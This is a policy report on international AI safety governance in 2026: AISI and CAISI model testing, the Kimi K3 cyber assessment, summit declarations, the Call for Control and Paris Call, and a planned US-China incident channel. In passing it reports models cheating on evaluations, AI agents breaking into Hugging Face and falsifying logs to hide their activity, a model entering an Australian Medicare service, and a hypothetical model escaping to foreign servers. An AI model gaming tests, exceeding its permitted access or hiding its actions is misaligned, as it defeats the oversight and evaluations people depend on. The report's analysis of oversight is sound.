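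Models can also distort their own scores through what AISI calls cheating, which means going outside the assigned task or breaking the rules of a test. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the institute's research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. A model that finds the answer key in the test environment will look better at hacking than it is, unless the tester reads the logs. Two laboratories running the same software could report different scores if only one of them discarded such runs.

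A common threshold therefore needs a common method that specifies the tools, the limits, the number of attempts, the grader and how cheating is treated. This is harder than it was for chips, because the method also becomes outdated. A limit of 100 million tokens may be generous now but unrealistically low once computing gets cheaper. To stop developers from training for the test, the institutes could publish the procedure but share some of the tasks only among themselves. That would work between Britain and Japan, but probably not between the United States and China.

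Laboratories can avoid many accidental differences between their tests by running the same software with the same settings, although they still have to agree on the settings. AISI has released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, as open source, and AI safety organisations in many countries use the institute's tools.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI have also tested models together without the rest of the network. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

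The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for intermediate steps. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

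| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but no model had completed this network before April 2026, when a preview of Anthropic's Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts. An open-weight model completed it about three months later. These results can be compared only because AISI used the same simulated network each time.

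However, ten attempts is a small number. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it would fail all ten about 35% of the time, and two laboratories running identical tests would disagree 45% of the time about whether it could complete the attack at all. More attempts would fix this fairly cheaply. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March 2026 of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated attack. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about £6,500, and a model with a 10% success rate would almost never fail them all.

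The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a common scale of cyber ability. They estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. An extra 400 points on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. The method can compare models that have not done all the same tasks, but the estimate is less certain when a model has done fewer of them. Kimi K3's position is based on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

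The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For someone without special access, Kimi K3 might therefore be more useful for hacking than a stronger American model that refuses to help.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

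The two institutes published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. After that deadline, a warning could no longer have changed what the public could download. But neither institute could have required Moonshot to wait or add safeguards, and there was no agreed standard under which the model's result would have justified asking for either.

### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

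A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to selected partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations did get access. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

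In public, Anthropic gave no reason for the decision. It announced only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations and AISI had still tested it, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

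A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, which is consistent with this policy only if the US government had tested it first.

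The security argument has some merit. As with the customer lists in June, a delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, and every extra organisation that holds a new model is another target for thieves. But giving a model to an allied government laboratory is much less risky than launching it publicly. Excluding the laboratory also removes a chance to find problems that the first team missed. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI.

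Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected this to continue. He thought Washington increasingly treated its AI lead as a security asset, and that a British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years would be "unserious".

AISI's exclusion was short, at least for some models. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the British government said this followed work with developers and the US government. AISI now seems to need the US government's agreement as well as the developer's, and either can withdraw it before the next launch.

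### Would legal powers help?

In November 2024 Peter Kyle promised a law that would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government then moved away from the idea. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Baroness Lloyd answered a similar question in October by describing the institute's work as scientific research (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

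The Mythos 5.1 decision made that position harder to defend. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that losing access threatens AISI's whole way of working, which depends on developers' goodwill. In November a parliamentary committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of any legal right to obtain models or power to halt a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also notes that nobody has to act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. At present, a developer could release a model even if AISI had found a serious danger in it before launch.

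A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It also could not force an American company to defy its own government. A developer facing conflicting orders would probably leave the British market. The EU has more customers and a law already in force, but after months of talks its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still had only the older Mythos 5 in September.

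Compulsion could also reduce the access AISI now gets. Developers have let its staff test models without the usual safeguards and have discussed the results with them. A company under legal orders might supply only what the law required and refer other requests to its lawyers. Parliament could limit this risk by keeping the voluntary arrangements and reserving legal powers for cases where a developer refuses.

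A right to access models would help most with companies that want British customers and have no instructions from Washington to withhold them. AISI can test open-weight models without permission once the weights are public. It planned to test Kimi K3 more fully at that point, although anyone else could then download the model too.

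## Summit declarations and leaders' appeals, 2023 to 2026

AISI can find that a model is dangerous, but only a government can act on the finding. Since 2023 governments have signed several international declarations on AI safety, none of them binding. At first, governments tended to commit to less as more of them signed. In autumn 2026, after a series of incidents, some leaders began asking for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new international institution.

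### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Computer Weekly reported. They also promised a new scientific network to follow the technology, according to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*. They largely kept that promise. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international report on the evidence, first published in full in January 2025, and ten of the signatories' institutes began testing models together, though without China.

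In Seoul in May 2024, 27 states and the EU agreed to set shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. China did not sign. Governments and companies expected to define the thresholds at the next summit, in Paris, but TVC News reports that the summit "went the other way", and no shared thresholds followed. Developers had also promised in Seoul to write their own thresholds. Those promises lasted better, and California's law and the EU code now require similar safety frameworks.

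The Paris statement of February 2025 called for open, inclusive and ethical AI. China was among the 58 countries that signed it, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The United States warned that regulation could slow innovation, while Britain said the text was too vague about global governance. One concrete item was an observatory run with the International Energy Agency, which launched it that April. The observatory covers AI's energy use, not the safety of models.

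The United States and China both signed the AI summit declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, along with 84 other countries and two international organisations. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* describes its main practical proposal, a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons" where anyone could find testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. Finland and Norway's call for common standards seven months later didn't mention the Commons.

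The American delegation had rejected global governance of AI the day before the declaration came out, but it could sign because the declaration created none. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as evidence that the text suited AI companies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical and called the commitments "not completely inconsequential". He wanted countries to build binding law on them.

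*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) suggests that governments lost interest in common safety rules partly because AI was improving so fast, and each wanted to profit from it before its rivals did. In 2026, the speed of improvement began to renew some of those governments' interest in common rules.

### The incidents behind the appeals

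In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that some of their models had hacked outside organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all said that development should slow down.

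Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. Governments license their own arms makers, but Norway has no such power over a company in San Francisco, so Støre needed other countries.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, was more skeptical of the warnings. He called figures like 10% a "gut vibe check" and not a mathematical result, and said a few Silicon Valley companies could use safety rules to shut out competitors, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He is right that nobody has the data to calculate such a number, but the case for testing and incident reports doesn't depend on one, because the break-ins had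 already happened.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carried the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Kenya and South Africa had joined WAICO, China's new AI organisation, two months earlier and evidently saw no conflict between belonging to it and supporting the appeal.

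The leaders asked for three things:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
- governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise;
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

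The signatories address their demand for mandatory testing to companies, which is odd because only a law can make a test mandatory. Their demands on governments don't include such a law, though any signatory could pass one at home, and the EU already requires evaluation of the most powerful models on its market. The signatories also don't ask anyone to slow down, although the executives whose warnings they cite had just proposed that.

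The capability thresholds would be harder to write than they sound, because they would need a common test of the kind the national institutes are still developing.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer something similar inside the UN. But DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it came under the UN. DCNews reads this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN.

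The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland were not on the list at the launch. By late November it had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Gill did not name the twelve newcomers, so his total doesn't show whether France or Britain has joined. Both governments have since promoted their own texts with similar demands, so they probably object to little of the substance.

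#### New agreements or existing law

The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought the appeal misidentified the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP, in a report on cash.ch, that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate and the companies would carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, make developers liable, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

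The sponsors' closest thing to a reply is about speed. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the proposals because those groups are smaller and more focused than the UN, and the text calls on states to build on existing mechanisms before creating new ones. That might save a few years, but it doesn't explain why the signatories shouldn't enforce existing law in the meantime.

Spielkamp's point applies most directly to the European Commission. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the appeal seven weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. But current law would not do everything he wants. The EU AI Act has no prison sentences, and its maximum fine for these developers, 3% of turnover, reaches €1 billion only for companies with turnover above about €33 billion. The Act may not cover a break-in by an unreleased model during an internal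 test. American hacking law mostly punishes people who break in on purpose, and intent is hard to show when a model escapes from a test its developer thought was sealed. Governments could enforce existing law and negotiate new rules at the same time, because the two tasks would occupy mostly different officials.

### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted the companies to sign too. He had raised the idea at the G7 summit in Évian in June, where Altman asked for an "international forum" on AI safety. But Washington's order against Anthropic's models, issued a few days earlier, overshadowed the discussion (Newsday, 2026). On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

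Six states signed that day: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) also lists four civil-society groups and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana and Synthesia. Some of the ten make specialised products such as image or video generators, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had models at the very front of the field. Google and Meta did not sign that day.

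According to a summary of the French communiqué in ABC Color, developers of advanced models promised to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight and build ways to interrupt a model. Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted similar evaluation duties when they signed the EU code in 2025. The promise on interrupting models goes beyond California's current law, which followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Developers can't interrupt open-weight models once people have downloaded them, and several signatories publish such models.

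States also agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and to set up confidential channels where whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating models, based partly on the work of the network of national institutes. The framework is meant to cover loss of control, cyber attacks, and biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

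They also plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public repository. This would make models much easier to compare, provided the laboratories also run their tests in the same way.

The text has no sanctions, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gave no timetable either. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with everything in the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

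In a video message on 23 November, Macron proposed that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets, and said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. France can't impose such a condition alone, because EU law determines which models companies may sell in Europe. The list of participants for Macron's own meeting included no EU officials, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*.

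The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. The United States was not among them either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

### The UN's scientific panel and the Bridgetown summit

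States disagree about the risks as well as the rules, and the UN has set up a body to advise on the evidence. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States voting against, to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel assesses research and has no power over developers or governments. Its first brief covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control. It was published on the same day as the Call for Control, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed both, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

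The second brief, published on 22 November, was aimed more at countries that will never train a frontier model. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's advice that these countries can build narrower systems or adapt open-weight models, and so get the benefits of AI while avoiding many of its risks. This is sensible advice about the systems a country chooses to use, but it doesn't protect the country from a model that someone runs elsewhere.

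Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made that point the next day at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which she hosted with Guterres. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, she said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed an off switch for the systems it buys. An off switch would help with systems that Barbados has bought, but an agent that hacks a bank may belong to someone else. Barbados would then need the liability rules that the Paris signatories have promised to clarify.

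Small states also have few people to respond to an attack. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The Call for Control proposes sharing incident reports, but this won't help much in countries that have no one to read them.

Guterres and Mottley called on states to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks. Gill described it as a structure for countries building their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres has also proposed a fund to help poorer countries and is seeking about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts named no donors in their statement. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework and the fund.

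The next regular AI summit after New Delhi will be in Geneva in 2027. The Swiss hosts could take up the risk thresholds that governments promised in Seoul and dropped in Paris. They would then have to get the United States to accept more than it did in New Delhi, or settle for fewer signatures.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the presidency to seek a single global set of AI principles and standards, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit there on 27 and 28 November 2027.

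10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles proposed by Burnham. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI must serve the public good and be kept away from bad actors. The first three principles resemble those in the Call for Control and the Paris Call, while the fourth is so broad that no government would refuse it.

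Burnham's reasons were partly domestic. The week before, hackers had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The government believed the hackers had used AI but had not yet identified them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also cited a letter in which AISI said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI was highly uncertain about how soon that problem would arise.

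The first and most concrete step in the plan is for AISI to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. If the standards define how to run a test and what counts as a reportable incident, other governments will have specific rules to accept or amend. Otherwise, negotiators will start from principles that dozens of states have already endorsed in some form.

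| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Manchester Compact (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 27–28 November 2027 |
| Signed | At launch, 20 states and the European Commission; 32 states and the Commission by late November | At launch, 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil-society groups; 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | Nobody yet |
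| Present without signing at launch | None named | Leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone; the US Treasury Secretary | – |
| Duties on companies | Test before release; allow independent evaluation | Disclose risks; allow independent evaluation; be able to interrupt a model | Disclose risks; report incidents; allow independent checks |
| Duties on states | Coordinate standards; share incident reports; explore an institution | Build a common evaluation framework; clarify liability; open channels for whistleblowers | To be negotiated |
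| Verification | Possibly by a future institution | Independent evaluators and a public repository of results | Independent experts, with standards proposed by AISI |
| Sanctions | None | None; Macron has suggested conditions on market access | None proposed so far |

#### Washington and Beijing

The compact will need American and Chinese approval, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. Both countries belong to the G20, which normally works by consensus, so either could weaken the text or block it. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

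The G20 has adopted a declaration without full consensus before, in Johannesburg in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the summit. One person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that Britain would need something like a "coalition of the willing", and another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Such a coalition could agree on stricter rules than the whole G20 could, but it would not include the two countries that build nearly all frontier models.

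The coalition's members could still make the standards a condition of selling AI in their own markets, as Macron suggested. That would work on products that companies want to sell widely, but would do little about models that developers keep for their own research or offer only in their home countries.

Britain is also in an awkward position to press Washington. AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gives its proposed standards some authority. But if Burnham pushes too hard for rules that Trump dislikes, AISI, which he relies on for advice, could lose early access to American models, as it did in September.

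According to Politico, Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together in London after the 2008 financial crisis. That meeting led to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators without a treaty. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, a former chair of that board, has proposed a similar body for "technology stability". Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because the crash had already hurt the American economy badly and the US government wanted a joint response.

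Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could create the same kind of opening, and recommends preparing treaty texts and agreed "red lines" in advance so governments can adopt them quickly. Politico expects Burnham to avoid a major announcement in Miami and begin with private talks. If those talks produce a detailed draft that Washington or Beijing won't sign in 2027, it could still be useful after an incident worse than the break-in at Hugging Face.

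## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, whose approval the Manchester Compact would need, agreed in September 2026 to hold regular direct talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. By mid-November, neither country had said publicly what would count as an incident.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held only one round of formal talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them in California. According to World Journal, China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the White House and the State Department led the American one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, so the chip dispute was part of the talks.

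In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification. It also didn't cover AI systems that detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, although an error in one could mislead the person who decides.

Presidents Trump and Xi restarted the talks in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This time trade negotiators took charge. Scholars at Fudan University noted that the trade teams already had a fairly frequent and stable channel, but expected the change to tie the AI talks more closely to export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held its first session during trade talks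 from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

### One agreement, two texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own account. In both accounts, the governments commit to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by the end of November, and to a communication channel for incidents.

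The US and China disagree on what to call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese version refers only to artificial intelligence (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but didn't adopt it (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The difference probably won't affect which models the channel covers, because the US government uses "super intelligence" for AI in general and not for a particular level of capability.

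More importantly, the governments also disagree about the dialogue's purpose. The Chinese foreign ministry called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

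Trump also ruled out sharing technology. He told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Raschka measured a much smaller gap of about three months for the best open-weight model. An incident channel is one of the few things both governments can accept, because it requires neither global rules nor shared technology.

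### What the channel needs

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Ohio during a test. The Chinese government can warn the US government only if it knows about the break-in, and the company may be the only one that does. Paul Triolo, a Chinese technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

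Neither country has a reporting requirement that clearly covers such a case. The United States has no federal requirement, and the laws in California and New York send reports to state offices and would probably not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. But the rule mainly applies to operators whose own systems are affected, and it may not cover a developer whose model causes damage abroad.

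Even a friendly government can wait months to learn of an AI incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government didn't hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

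#### Deciding what counts

The two governments also need a shared definition of an incident. Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two tests give different results for only one of the four events below, the break-in at Hugging Face.

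| Event | Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| An OpenAI model enters the Australian Medicare service | No | Probably not |
| An American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese model escapes to rented servers in Malaysia and harms nobody | No | No |

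Neither test covers the hypothetical event in the last row, though it may be the one safety researchers would most want to hear about. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is better suited to accidents, because a government that has ordered an attack won't announce it. The victim could still use the channel to ask whether an attack was deliberate, but would have little reason to believe a denial.

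A definition also needs a threshold for how serious an event must be before one government tells the other. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, as Stan reports, but the two governments could disagree about which incidents qualify. If the threshold is too low, officials will get so many alerts that they stop reading them. OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune. If the threshold is too high, the first message may arrive after the other country has decided that it is under attack.

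#### Who answers, and how much they reveal

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI institutes or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI is an obvious candidate on the American side, although Beijing might be wary of confiding in an institute that assesses Chinese models for the US government. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would run the channel, according to EconoTimes. Sisson said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, communication should quickly reach both leaders.

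The last requirement is a way to protect sensitive information, which Triolo thinks will determine how long the channel lasts. A useful first warning could briefly state when the incident began, which networks it affected, how to recognise the agent's traffic and whether the developer has stopped the agent. None of that would reveal a model's weights or training methods. Warning the other side about an agent that got in through an unknown software flaw would be harder, because the warning would reveal the flaw and the recipient could use it elsewhere. Neither government has published rules for such cases.

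The sender may not know exactly what happened either. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their activity. A developer in that position might need days to work out what its own models had done, so officials on both sides would have to accept that early warnings might be partly wrong.

### What the nuclear hotline did

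Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text, not speech. The two governments set it up in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. A US-China AI channel could carry a similar message, for example that an AI agent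 attacking Chinese networks had escaped from a test and its developer was shutting it down.

But the hotline didn't slow the arms race, and at first neither government had a duty to use it. They didn't agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The AI channel still has no comparable agreement. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that unless the US and China agree on when to give notice and how to respond, either country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

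AI incidents are also harder to explain convincingly. Johnson's aircraft belonged to his own armed forces, and he knew where he had sent them. An AI agent may belong to a private company and attack through rented servers in a third country, so the company's government may know less about the attack than the victim does. A government could also launch a deliberate attack and call it an accident.

A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The September agreement included a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, but that plan is separate from the AI channel.

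### The Shenzhen meeting and the chip rule

The BIS rule on rented computing, released on 16 November, took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing had threatened countermeasures, but Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks and China's account of the meeting omitted them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

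The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China. But he still opposed worldwide rules, and told other leaders in Shenzhen that he was against "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

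Bessent described a more specific result, an agreement between the two presidents that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is looser. Bessent didn't say what makes an operation "major", and a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is arguably "involved".

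The two governments also confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, UDN reported. Bessent expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to World Journal's *川普下周訪中促AI對話 貝森特讚美中破冰 預告年底第4度川習會*. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the meeting was to start a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them.

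### Whether the chip dispute will spoil the channel

Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and events in November partly support him. Xi welcomed Trump warmly two days after the chip rule came out, and the two governments still set a date for the AI talks. American and Chinese officers also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

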